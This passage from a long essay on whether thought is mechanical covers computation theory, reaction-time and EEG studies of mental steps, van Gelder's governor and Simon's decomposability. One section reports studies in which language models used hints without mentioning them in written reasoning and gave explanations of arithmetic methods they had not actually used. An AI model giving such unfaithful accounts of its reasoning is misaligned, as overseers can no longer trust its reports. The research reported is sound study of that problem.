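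Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. With a dial and a record of past inputs added, the first machine still counts as running the second machine's program, even though it never checks for primes. Chalmers therefore requires the program's state to have many parts, each matching a separate region of the object, and requires those regions to affect one another as the program specifies. Very few objects pass this test for a complicated program, and a rock does not.

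This seems to answer Putnam, but an object might still run more than one program. Suppose a circuit outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high means true, the circuit computes "and". If high means false, the same circuit computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that even on accounts like Chalmers's, one system could run several complicated programs at once, so if running the right program were enough for a mind, the system might have several minds. That is awkward for a theory of consciousness but matters less for intelligence, because a circuit that opens the right valve does so whether people take high to mean true or false.

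In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) falls back on a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a program running on one particular input. Chalmers would call this a mere trace of the program, but he mentions a puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin that makes traces harder to dismiss. Blocking an unused connection changes nothing that actually happens in the system, so it is hard to see how it could change the system's experience. Yet it does change what the system would have done under other conditions, and therefore which program it is running.

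The puzzle is serious for anyone who thinks that running a program produces experience. But people asking about intelligence largely want to know what a system would have done in other circumstances. A good chess player can answer moves that the opponent never makes. A film of a grandmaster's winning game can't play chess, because it can't respond to different moves.

In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini instead ties computing to a mechanism's function. On his account, a mechanism computes if its function is to turn some states into others by a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on their material. An adding machine computes whether its digits are cogs or voltages. A stomach doesn't, because digestion depends on the chemistry of food, and neither does a rock, because it has no function.

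Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, think Piccinini's account still depends on an observer, because someone has to choose which physical differences count as different states and where the mechanism ends. They add that if two unlike machines perform the same computation, the computation is an abstract type, and somebody must decide which objects belong to it. But the shape two footballs share is abstract in the same sense, and a ball rolls downhill whether or not anyone classifies it. Piccinini's account is weaker in its use of function. He and Agüera y Arcas both need organs to have functions regardless of anyone's interests, and philosophers disagree about what gives organs those functions.

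### Computing without being a computer

In *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that the brain can't literally be a computer because nobody can program it. People who think otherwise often point to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed that a network of simple on-off units can carry out any logical operation if its connections have the right strengths. For example, if a unit switches on when its inputs add up to at least 2, two connections of strength 1 make it an "and", because it needs both inputs. Two connections of strength 2 make it an "or", because either input is enough.

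Brette replies that somebody has to choose the 1s and 2s in the model. They are settings that the modeller adjusts from outside and leaves fixed while the network runs. In the brain, synapse strengths are variables that change through the brain's own processes, with no outside user to adjust them. A heap of transistors isn't a computer just because someone could wire it to compute anything.

Brette argues that evolution doesn't program the brain, because genes don't list the strengths of synapses and natural selection has no goal. He also argues that the brain doesn't program itself in any useful sense, since a cat can't rewire itself to play chess.

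This is a good argument against calling the brain a computer, but not against the claim that the brain computes. Brette makes the same distinction and says it is why philosophers mostly argue about the second claim. The machine that adds 1 computes, even though its four rules are fixed and nobody can program it without rebuilding it. Changing synapses don't rule out computation either, because a program can store connection strengths as numbers and include rules for altering them as it runs, as programs that learn do.

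Brette also says that a *person* isn't programmable. This is harder to accept, because Turing's clerk can follow any table of rules, and handing one over looks like a way for a user to give instructions. The clerk may still get bored or refuse to follow them.

In his own summary of the book, Brette also makes a broader complaint that computation, codes and optimisation are engineers' ideas and suit living things badly, because brains develop and nobody assembles them. Brains have no designer, but a thing's origin doesn't settle what it does, since a hollow that water has worn in a stone holds rain as well as a bowl does.

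The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who once built computational models of cells in the visual system, is more concerned with what such models omit. In *Why the brain is not a computer*, Cooperrider (2026) introduces a podcast interview about her book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) and lists three ways scientists simplify: analogy, mathematics and reduction. Comparing the brain to a computer is one such analogy. It has been fruitful, partly because it lets researchers describe programs and ignore the biological tissue, but it may also have misled them.

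Bishop and Nasuto give the example of adenosine, which forms from some of the ATP that cells release and slowly damps the firing of neurons. A neuron's response therefore depends partly on its activity over some time, which a model that treats the neuron as a simple switch leaves out. A modeller could add adenosine as another variable and still have a computational model. But the simpler model's success is no evidence that the missing chemistry doesn't matter, especially for something the model wasn't built to explain, such as experience.

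### Consciousness and living bodies

Agüera y Arcas (2025) thinks the argument from function also covers experience. He writes that nobody talks about "fruit zombies" that pick only the fruit in a forest without recognising it, because recognising fruit just is being able to pick it out. He likewise treats consciousness as the ability to model other minds, including how they model one's own. AI assistants have to do this to be useful, so on his account they are conscious. The fruit example works for recognition, which is a skill. But people who ask whether an AI is conscious usually want to know whether it feels anything, and defining consciousness as a skill doesn't answer that question.

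Carr wrote as if Google had one view of the mind, but Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind holds nearly the opposite one. He states that his findings don't reflect his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that computation is a description of physical events, not something that occurs in them. Voltages exist whether or not anyone is looking, but a "mapmaker", a creature with experience, has to group them into symbols for some to count as 1 and others as 0. Since computation already requires someone with experience, he says, it can't be what produces experience.

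He answers the artificial kidney example with one about hearts. A mechanical heart pumps blood, but a real one also releases hormones and helps to regulate the body, and patients with mechanical hearts often suffer because the device copies only the function its designers picked out. In the same way, a computer that simulates photosynthesis makes no sugar. A functionalist can reply that the designers described the heart's function too narrowly, and that a device which also released the hormones would be enough. The photosynthesis example raises the better question of whether what the mind produces is more like sugar or more like a sum. A computer that simulates adding two numbers really does produce their sum, and the same is true of proofs and chess moves, but it may not be true of pain.

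Genes are hard to reconcile with Lerchner's claim about mapmakers. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, read genetic instructions three letters at a time. Agüera y Arcas, in *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, gives the example of CGA, which makes a ribosome add the building block arginine. CGG has the same effect. So ribosomes work with a finite alphabet and treat different strings as equivalent, and did so long before anybody described it. Lerchner holds that the mapmaker is the whole living organism, so he might say the cell does the grouping. But ribosomes also work in a test tube of cell extract, which is neither alive nor, presumably, conscious.

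Bishop and Nasuto largely agree with Lerchner, though they trace most of his points to earlier writers, including Searle. They add that consciousness depends on metabolism, because an animal has to keep itself alive, so hunger and injury matter to it, whereas nothing matters to a robot. They cite a small robot that Nasuto and colleagues built, controlled by a culture of living rat neurons. The culture received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors, but the robot showed no sign of understanding or of acting for itself. They take this to show that living tissue isn't enough without the organisation of a whole body. The result is weak evidence for that claim, because a dish of neurons also lacks the structure of a brain, which alone might explain the robot's failure.

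The neuroscientist Anil Seth also connects consciousness with life. In his book *Being You* (2021), he argues that the experience of being a self rests on the brain's predictions about the body, which help keep the body alive. He agrees with Agüera y Arcas that brains predict, but disagrees about what this implies for machines. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, yet he grants that today's AI systems are "arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways".

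In May 2026, the biologist Richard Dawkins declared that Claude was conscious, based on how well it talked. According to Bishop and Nasuto, Seth objected that Dawkins was confusing consciousness with intelligence. People can also make the reverse mistake and take an argument that machines feel nothing as proof that they can't think well. Lerchner denies that AI has concepts in the full sense, because he thinks concepts come from experience, but he still expects it to become a powerful tool. If he and Seth are both right, it could be true both that intelligence is entirely mechanical and that a conscious mind needs a living body.

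Lerchner's account of voltages is relevant to the claim that intelligence is discrete. In a digital circuit, a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation, because engineers design the parts to settle into a few stable states despite small variations. Nobody designed neurons to do this, so only experiments can show whether small variations make no difference in the brain too.

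## Whether thought moves in discrete steps

Psychologists have mostly looked for the steps in thinking by timing it. In 1850 Hermann von Helmholtz measured the speed of a nerve signal, which Johannes Müller, the leading physiologist of his day, had predicted nobody would ever do. Helmholtz stimulated a frog's nerve at two distances from the muscle and compared the delays. The signal travelled at only about 100 feet a second, so thinking probably took a measurable time too.

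### Subtracting one reaction from another

The Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders, in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* (1868), listed twelve things that happen between a stimulus and a response, from the first effect on the sense organ to the movement of the muscle. He couldn't time most of them separately, so he added a mental step to a task and measured how much longer the task took.

In one experiment, a person called out a vowel and another repeated it as fast as possible. A device traced both sounds on a turning cylinder, and a tuning fork vibrating 261 times a second was used to measure the time between them. In task A the second person knew which vowel was coming. In task B the vowel could be any of several, and the second person had to repeat whichever it was. In task C the second person repeated one particular vowel and kept quiet for the others, which required recognising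 the sound but not choosing a response.

| Task | What it requires | Average time | Fastest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | respond | 201 ms | 170.5 ms |
| B | recognise, choose and respond | 284 ms | 237.5 ms |
| C | recognise and respond | 237 ms | 212.6 ms |

Going by the average times, recognising the vowel takes 237 − 201 = 36 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second) and choosing the response takes 284 − 237 = 47 ms. Going by the fastest times, recognising takes 42 ms and choosing takes 25 ms. Donders averaged the two sets of differences and arrived at 39 ms for recognising and 36 ms for choosing. Which step takes longer therefore depends on whether one uses the average or the fastest times, and all these figures come from Donders himself on one evening. He found that many other people couldn't do task C without blurting out the wrong vowel, and he threw out a whole series for a single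 mistake.

The method also depends on the rest of the task staying the same when a step is added. Someone who knows which vowel is coming can get their mouth ready, which isn't possible in task B, so some of the extra 83 ms may come from lost preparation. The same kind of step can also take very different times. Choosing between two vowels added 56 ms when people repeated what they heard, but choosing between two colours added 154 ms on average when they answered red with one hand and white with the other. Donders thought this was because people had more practice at repeating sounds. That seems reasonable, but it means that choosing between two things has no fixed duration.

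Donders saw a similar problem in Helmholtz's later experiments on people, which compared reactions to stimuli on different parts of the skin. He wrote that someone who enters a room first by one door and then by another, to do various things there, is unlikely to take exactly the same time to come out by a third.

### Searching memory

A century later the American psychologist Saul Sternberg found a way to time mental steps without adding a new kind of step. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), he showed students between one and six digits, one at a time. Two seconds later he gave a warning signal and showed a test digit. The students pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if it hadn't. The eight students whose results he reported were wrong only 1.3 per cent of the time, so he could concentrate on their speed.

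Each extra digit in the list added about 38 ms to the average response time, which was close to 397 + 38 × *s* ms for a list of *s* digits. That gives 435 ms for one digit and 625 ms for six. Sternberg interpreted the 38 ms as the time for one comparison, and the 397 ms as the time for everything else, such as seeing the digit and pulling the lever. Lengthening the list avoids part of Donders's difficulty, because adding another comparison of the same kind is less likely to change the rest of the task than adding a new step.

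The times also led Sternberg to conclude that people go through the whole list even after finding the digit. If they stopped at a match, they would check only about half the list on average before answering "yes", but all of it before answering "no". Each extra digit would then slow "yes" answers half as much as "no" answers. In fact it slowed both about equally. Sternberg pointed out that searching the whole list could still be efficient if stopping to see whether there has been a match is slow compared with the comparisons themselves.

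The straight line suggests that people make one comparison after another, but it doesn't prove it. If all the comparisons started together and some took longer than others, a longer list would still take more time, because the person would have to wait for the slowest. Sternberg calculated the most time this could add if the comparisons didn't affect one another, and the delays he measured were larger. But the comparisons might affect one another by sharing a fixed amount of mental capacity. Six of them might then each run at a sixth of normal speed and all finish after 6 × 38 = 228 ms, the same time they would take one after another. The psychologist James Townsend showed in the early 1970s that, for reasons like this, researchers often can't tell from average reaction times whether operations happen one after another or at once.

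In 1969 Sternberg proposed a more general method called additive factors. Suppose blurring the test digit adds 30 ms to a response and making the list two digits longer adds 76 ms. If blur affects only the stage of seeing the digit, and list length affects only a later stage of comparing it with the list, then doing both should add 106 ms. If doing both adds 150 ms, the blur is presumably slowing the comparisons as well, so blur and list length both affect at least one stage.

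*Timing the Brain* (Posner, 2005) describes how the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene used this method. People had to decide whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Dehaene varied whether the number was a digit or a word ("3" or "three"), whether it was close to five (6) or far from it (9), and which hand people responded with. He expected the format to affect reading the number, the distance to affect comparing it with five, and the hand to affect making the response. People were slower with numbers close to five, and the delay was about the same for digits and words, and for either hand. That makes sense if people first turn "six" and "6" into the same quantity and then compare it with five.

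Nothing in the experiment forced the three effects to add, so the fact that they did is good evidence that they act on different processes. It's weaker evidence that each process finishes before the next begins. *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (Sternberg, 2013) discusses a task in which people name the colour of a printed word. Both a pale colour and a word that names a different colour slow them down, and the two effects add. Sternberg describes this as consistent with two successive stages, and the result doesn't show much more than that.

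### Processes that don't wait for each other

In 1979 the psychologist James McClelland proposed a "cascade" model of mental processes. *Reading Aloud* (Robidoux and Besner, 2017) explains that each process in the cascade passes on partial results before it finishes, and keeps updating them. Someone reading a smudged word would begin to consider possible words before settling on all the letters. McClelland showed that a cascade can also produce additive effects under some conditions.

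A row of water tanks shows how this could happen. Each tank drains into the next through a hole, and someone opens a tap over the first. A little water reaches the last tank almost at once, and no tank waits for the one before it to fill. But if each tank drains at a rate proportional to the water in it, the average time water takes to pass through the row is exactly the sum of the average times it spends in each tank. If the holes in the first and third tanks become partly blocked, each blockage adds its own delay. Someone who only timed the water could correctly infer that the blockages affect different tanks, but could easily make the mistake of thinking that the tanks work in separate stages, one finishing before the next starts.

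Reading experiments suggest that people may use both stages and cascades. Skilled readers are slower to read out rare words than common ones, and slower when the print is faint. In a list of real words, faint print slows the rare words more, so the two effects interact. But if the experimenter mixes made-up words into the list, faint print slows the same rare and common words equally, so the effects are additive. Robidoux and Besner couldn't reproduce the whole pattern with a well-known computer model of reading based on cascades. They suggest that people read in stages in some contexts and in a cascade in others. If so, whether reading aloud has discrete steps depends on what else is on the list.

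### Looking for steps in a single decision

Reaction times record only when the process ends. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to follow the brain's electrical activity during the process. But the signal is so noisy that researchers usually average many trials, which can hide steps. If the signal jumps suddenly on every trial but at slightly different moments, the average looks like a smooth slope.

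Weindel, Borst and van Maanen (2025), in *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram*, looked for steps in individual trials. They showed 26 people two striped patches and asked which had the higher contrast. The difference was always 5 percentage points, but the overall contrast varied. Raising it should make the patches faster to see but harder to tell apart. According to Piéron's law, people detect strong stimuli faster than weak ones. According to Fechner's law, perceived intensity grows with the logarithm of actual intensity, so people notice ratios more than differences. It is easier to tell 10 per cent from 15, a ratio of 1.5, than 80 from 85, a ratio of 1.06.

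The analysis found five events. Three came about 40, 110 and 200 ms after the patches appeared, and Weindel and colleagues attribute them to early vision, later vision and directing attention. The fourth came about 100 ms before the key press and looked like the start of the hand's movement. The fifth, just before the key press, looked like a signal that other researchers have linked to decisions. As the contrast rose, the intervals between the first three events got shorter, as Piéron's law predicts, while the intervals from the third event to the fifth got longer. Fechner's law mostly described these longer intervals well, though a straight line fitted one of them slightly better when people had to hurry.

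*Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series* (Weindel, van Maanen and Borst, 2024) explains how hidden multivariate pattern analysis works.

1. It assumes that each mental step appears in the recording as a brief burst, with its own pattern of strong and weak signals across the scalp.
2. It assumes that the same bursts occur on every trial in the same order, and that only the gaps between them vary.
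3. A computer tries different patterns and typical gaps, and keeps the ones that best fit all the trials.
4. It then estimates when each burst occurred on each trial, using the probable time of the burst before it.

The analysis assumes the order of the steps, so it could not have found that two of them overlap or swap places. When two signals overlap, it tends to detect only one. The five events are therefore no evidence that a decision is a sequence. However, the early intervals shrank with contrast and the later ones grew, which the method did not require. This finding supports a real difference between seeing and deciding.

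Some details also fit badly with the idea that each step finishes before the next begins. The event that looks like the start of the movement comes before the decision event. Weindel and colleagues think people start to move once they have a certain amount of evidence, and keep deciding while the hand is moving. The decision event looks like the top of a gradual ramp, whose slope was related to how often people were right. So the best recent evidence for steps includes a step that seems to unfold gradually and to overlap with another.

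In *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, Den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid assuming a fixed order between tasks. They reanalysed recordings of 24 people who had to name a colour and then judge whether a tone was high or low. When the tone came 1.2 seconds after the colour, people had almost always finished the first task, and the same kind of analysis found three operations in each task: taking in the stimulus, a central operation and responding. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise these operations, then used it on trials where the tone came after only 0.3 seconds. It found the same operations, but the order in which the two tasks' operations interleaved varied from person to person and from trial to trial, and was related to speed and accuracy. Within each task, the researchers accepted only plausible orders,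 so they didn't test whether someone can start responding before taking in the stimulus. But their result is hard to reconcile with a single fixed sequence that everyone follows when doing two things at once.

A more sweeping objection comes from Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*. Much brain research, they argue, treats the activity behind a mental process as a fixed map multiplied by a time course:

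A(t, x) = f(t) × g(x)

Here x is a place in the brain and t is a time. The pattern this describes is like a set of lamps on one dimmer switch, where some are brighter than others but all brighten and fade together. A travelling wave peaks in different places at different times, so no single map that strengthens and weakens as a whole can describe it. In the recordings that Alexander and colleagues review, large waves travelling across the cortex (the brain's outer layer) account for more than half of the variation in phase, which is roughly where each place is in its cycle. The waves travel differently on different trials, so averaging across trials removes most of them. Subtracting one average from another may then leave a component that never occurred on any single trial.

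This is a serious problem for subtracting brain maps. It's less of a problem for Donders, who subtracted only times. Alexander and colleagues quote his remark about the doors as a doubt about his own method, but he was writing about Helmholtz's. The pattern analysis of single trials avoids some of the averaging, but it still assumes that each event has a fixed map, and a slow wave would fit that assumption poorly. But a wave passes through places in order, so finding waves doesn't by itself show that thinking has no order in time.

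### A hand that drifts towards the wrong picture

Pressing a key is all or nothing, so it could make a gradual process look sudden. Spivey, Grosjean and Knoblich (2005), in *Continuous attraction toward phonological competitors*, recorded the movement of a computer mouse instead. They showed 42 students two pictures in the top corners of a screen, and half a second later a recorded voice named one of the pictures. The students had usually started moving the mouse upwards by then. When the voice said "candle" and the other picture was a jacket, the mouse went fairly directly to the candle. When the other picture was a candy, the mouse stayed near the middle for longer before turning, as though both words were affecting its path at once.

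An average curve could again be misleading, because students may have heard "candle" correctly and gone straight to it on some trials, but started towards the candy and then corrected themselves on others. The paths would then fall into two groups, one nearly straight and one sharply bent. Spivey and colleagues measured how far each path strayed from a straight line and found a single group, with most paths curving moderately. A standard measure of whether data have two peaks came to 0.38, well below the usual cutoff of 0.555. They concluded that the mind partly considers both words at once, and that this partial activity directly affects the hand's movement.

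But a curved hand movement doesn't require gradual word recognition. *Trajectories emerging from discrete versus continuous processing models in phonological competitor tasks* (van der Wel, Eder and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the curves with a model that recognises words in a single discrete step. The hand starts by moving straight up. Once the model has identified the word, it issues a second command, towards the right picture, and the arm blends the two movements into a curve. "Candle" and "candy" start with the same sounds, so they take longer to tell apart. The second command then comes later, and the hand stays near the middle for longer.

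Spivey, Dale and colleagues, in *Do Curved Reaching Movements Emerge From Competing Perceptions?* (2010), accepted that this model could produce the original curves but gave several reasons to doubt it. In similar experiments, people's eyes often flick briefly to the wrong picture, so the wrong word must sometimes cause a movement. In the original data, at least for pictures on the right, the hand headed in a slightly different direction from the start when the two names were similar. They also cited an experiment with three pictures, with the target, say a goat, at the top in the middle, a ghost on one side and a pickle on the other. Both commands in the discrete model would then be straight up, so it predicts no curve, but the mouse curved towards the ghost.

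This counts strongly against that model. A different discrete model, in which people sometimes guess "ghost" and then correct themselves, could still produce a curved average path, and the reply does not report whether the paths in the three-picture experiment fell into two groups. Spivey and colleagues also grant that some movements are discrete. In another experiment, people had to click on a green square, and on a few trials a different square turned green after they had started moving. On about 90 per cent of those trials the mouse turned sharply, as if the hand had received one command and then another, so a good theory has to allow for sudden changes of mind.

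Most researchers who model such tasks now seem to favour a mixture of continuous and discrete processing. In *The Unfolding Action Model of Initiation Times, Movement Times, and Movement Paths*, Buc Calderon and colleagues describe a consensus that information flows continuously between the stages of thinking. They say most models still keep one discrete step, a threshold that activity must cross before movement can start, but they think even this step is questionable.

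### An engine with no calculations

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the Australian philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that the idea of mental steps may be a poor starting point. His main example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the 1780s to keep their speed steady. An engineer today might do this in steps: measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the throttle, move it, and start again.

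Watt's governor does the job without any of these steps. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and the arms, which connect to the throttle, reduce the steam. When it slows down, the balls drop and let in more. This equation describes the movement of the arms:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

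Here θ is the angle between each arm and the spindle, ω is the speed of the engine, and n is a gearing ratio, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The length of the arms is l, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r is a measure of friction in the hinges. The left-hand side is the rate at which the arms' speed changes. The terms on the right represent, in order, the spindle's rotation pushing the arms out, gravity pulling them down, and friction slowing them.

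At a steady speed, the arms settle where the first two terms cancel, at cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute and 69 degrees at 70. But the angle also changes the throttle, and therefore ω, while ω is changing the angle, so the governor has no separate measuring and adjusting steps.

Van Gelder's dynamical hypothesis is that minds are more like the governor than like Turing's clerk. They consist of quantities that change continuously and influence one another, and they should be described with equations like this one. Some models of decision-making already have this form. In these models, a person's preference for one option over another drifts up and down as they think, and they choose when it reaches a certain level.

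The governor shows that a job can seem to need a series of calculations when it doesn't. It doesn't show that this is true of all thinking, because a governor only responds to what the engine is doing now. It can't prepare for tomorrow's load or do long division. Carrying a 1 from one column to the next does seem to be a discrete step, even if the brain activity behind it isn't. Like a pendulum, the governor is continuous but still mechanical, so van Gelder's hypothesis challenges the claim that thought moves in discrete steps but not the claim that it is mechanical.

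In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing wrote that, strictly speaking, no real machine is discrete, though people can usually ignore the positions of a light switch between off and on. He doubted that anyone could ignore such in-between states in the nervous system, because a small difference in the size of a signal reaching a neuron can make a large difference to what the neuron does next. A neuron either fires or doesn't, but the timing of its firing and the voltage that triggers it vary continuously.

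He didn't think this prevented digital computers from imitating minds. His example was the differential analyser, a machine that solved equations using continuously turning parts. Asked for the value of π, it would give a slightly different answer each time. A digital computer couldn't predict the exact answer, but it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of, say, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Someone questioning both machines would find it very hard to tell them apart.

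This seems right as far as behaviour goes. A digital copy of a particular person's brain might soon stop matching that person, because tiny rounding errors can grow, just as a weather forecast goes wrong after a week or two. But the copy could still behave as a person might, as a weather simulation still produces realistic weather long after its forecasts have become useless. So continuity isn't a good argument against intelligent digital machines. However, imitating a process in discrete steps doesn't show that the process itself has steps. A film, for example, shows a pendulum's continuous swing as 24 still pictures a second.

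### The steps a language model writes down

Language models run on digital hardware, so at the lowest level they work in discrete steps. Many also write out their reasoning in ordinary language before answering. These written steps look a lot like what Newell and Simon recorded when people thought aloud over puzzles, and in both cases we can ask whether the recorded steps are the ones that produce the answer. With a model, researchers can investigate this by changing one detail of a problem and running it again, or by examining the model's internal calculations.

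*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an experiment in which models answered the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

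In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of its internal features (patterns of activity that the researchers could interpret) estimated the size of the answer, while another determined that it must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method schools teach, in which you add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry 1. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. It gave this explanation after answering, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written *before* an answer is equally unreliable.

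Researchers can test that by tampering with the reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. It often did on some kinds of question and hardly ever did on others. This may be partly because models sometimes don't need the written steps. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints so complicated that the models had to work them out in writing to use them. In those cases, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used the hint.

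Turing's clerk could replace a state of mind with a note explaining how to continue. When a model can't do a calculation without writing down an intermediate result and reading it back, that result is such a note and is one of the steps. When the model could have answered without it, the writing may be closer to commentary. People are probably similar. Someone multiplying 47 by 86 on paper depends on the figures they write down, and rubbing one out would change the answer. But a person's explanation of why they trust a new colleague may describe steps they never took.

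## Whether the mind comes apart into separate components

Even if thinking moves in steps, it might be impossible to study or change one step without disturbing the rest. The mechanical view therefore requires decomposition, meaning that the mind can be divided into separate parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, who had helped write the Logic Theorist, gave a general reason to expect this of complicated systems.

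### Two watchmakers

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Customers phone often, and whenever either man answers, his unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so after a call he has to start that watch again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. This takes 111 small jobs (100 + 10 + 1), but a call undoes only the one he is working on.

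Suppose the chance of a call is *p* each time a watchmaker adds a part. To get through *n* parts in a row without a call, he will on average have to add this many:

(1/(1 − p)ⁿ − 1) / p

If *p* is 0.01, Tempus, with *n* = 1,000, has to place about 2.3 million parts to finish a watch. Hora, with *n* = 10, has to place 10.6 for each job and about 1,170 for the watch. At ten seconds a part, Hora finishes in a little over three hours, while Tempus needs 268 days of continuous work, about 2,000 times as long. Simon estimated 4,000 times because he counted only five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts. An interrupted attempt takes about that much, but nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten parts.

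Hora's advantage depends heavily on the phone. With one call per thousand parts, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long.

Simon argued that complex things can evolve much faster if they pass through stable simpler forms, so most complex things in nature should consist of parts within parts. He didn't take the parable's numbers seriously as biology. But the parable is only about how a thing gets built, and doesn't explain how the finished thing works. For example, the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, but neither they nor our cells could now survive without the other.

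Simon gave a similar argument about solving problems. A safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, has 100¹⁰ combinations, so a burglar who guesses blindly needs about fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve them one at a time in about 500 tries. Simon thought people solve hard problems by noticing signs of progress that work like the clicks. This explains why a mind would benefit from problems that can be solved one part at a time, though some problems, like the bicycle lock, can't be.

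### Strong ties inside, weak ties between

Few things divide perfectly, so Simon defined a looser condition. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and the interactions between its parts are weak but not zero. His example was a building with perfect outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. In symbols, the temperature *Tᵢ* of cubicle *i* changes like this:

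dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

Here *rᵢⱼ* is how readily heat flows between cubicles *i* and *j*. It is large if only a partition separates them, small if a room wall does, and zero if they don't touch.

Suppose one room has cubicles at 10 and 20 degrees and the room next door has cubicles at 26 and 32. Within a few hours the first room settles at about 15 and the second at about 29, almost unaffected by each other. Over several days both drift to 22. During that drift, each room affects the other only through its average temperature, so it would make almost no difference if the second room's cubicles had started at 28 and 30. Someone studying the first room can ignore the second for a few hours, and after that needs only one thermometer in the second room.

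Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems behave this way, but he thought a great many real ones do. It is hard to tell from the brain's layout whether it is one of them. He noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong interactions over long distances, so the parts of the brain that affect each other most needn't be neighbours.

### Marr's levels and Fodor's modules

The neuroscientist David Marr applied the idea of separate parts to sight. In *Vision* (1982) he also distinguished three levels at which someone can explain a system, using a cash register as an example.

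- **Computation:** what the system works out, and why. The register adds prices, and addition is the right operation partly because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which a customer unpacks the basket.
- **Algorithm:** how it does this. It might add the right-hand digits first and carry, or it might convert everything to binary.
- **Implementation:** what physically carries out the algorithm, such as cogs or transistors.

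A complete description of an adding machine's cogs wouldn't explain why addition is useful in a shop. The parts at one level of description also don't have to match the parts at another, since the step "carry the 1" may not correspond to any single cog.

Marr had good evidence that some parts of vision can work independently of others. Around 1960 Béla Julesz made pairs of random-dot pictures that were identical except that he had shifted a square patch of dots slightly sideways in one of them. Either picture alone looks like television static. When each eye sees a different one, a square seems to float in front of the background or behind it. The brain can therefore work out depth from the difference between the two eyes' images without first recognising an object.

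In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on modules, parts of the mind that each do one job using only a limited store of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine marks of a module in Fodor's sense, including speed and operating whether or not the person wants it to. The most important is the limit on information, which the Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates. Two lines are the same length, but the one ending in reversed arrowheads looks longer than the one ending in ordinary arrowheads. It still looks longer after someone has measured both, so whatever produces the appearance seems unable to use what the person now knows.

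Some people see the Müller-Lyer illusion more strongly than others. In a study from the 1960s, adults in Western countries were more susceptible than most others, and hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari were almost immune. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, conclude that what people see while growing up shapes their visual system. They accept that this doesn't show that adults can change how they see the lines by learning that they are equal in length. So the illusion is still good evidence for a module, but not for one fixed at birth.

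Speech is a harder case for Fodor. If a cough replaces the first sound of "_eel" in "the _eel is on the axle", people hear "wheel", but if the sentence ends with "orange", they hear "peel". Both are English words, so a list of English words couldn't explain the difference. A defender might say that the language module's own dictionary links *wheel* with *axle*. That is possible, but allowing a module's private store to contain more information weakens the claim that the store is limited.

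Fodor thought only part of the mind was modular. He excluded reasoning because it can draw on anything a person knows. Later writers such as Peter Carruthers argued that reasoning is modular too, but they had to relax the definition of a module to do so.

### What brain damage can separate

In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison for epilepsy removed part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. Afterwards Molaison could repeat a string of digits about as well as other people, but he could form almost no lasting memories of new events. That alone doesn't show that short-term and long-term memory are separate. Remembering a conversation for a week might simply be harder than remembering six digits for a few seconds, in which case damage to a single memory system would affect it first.

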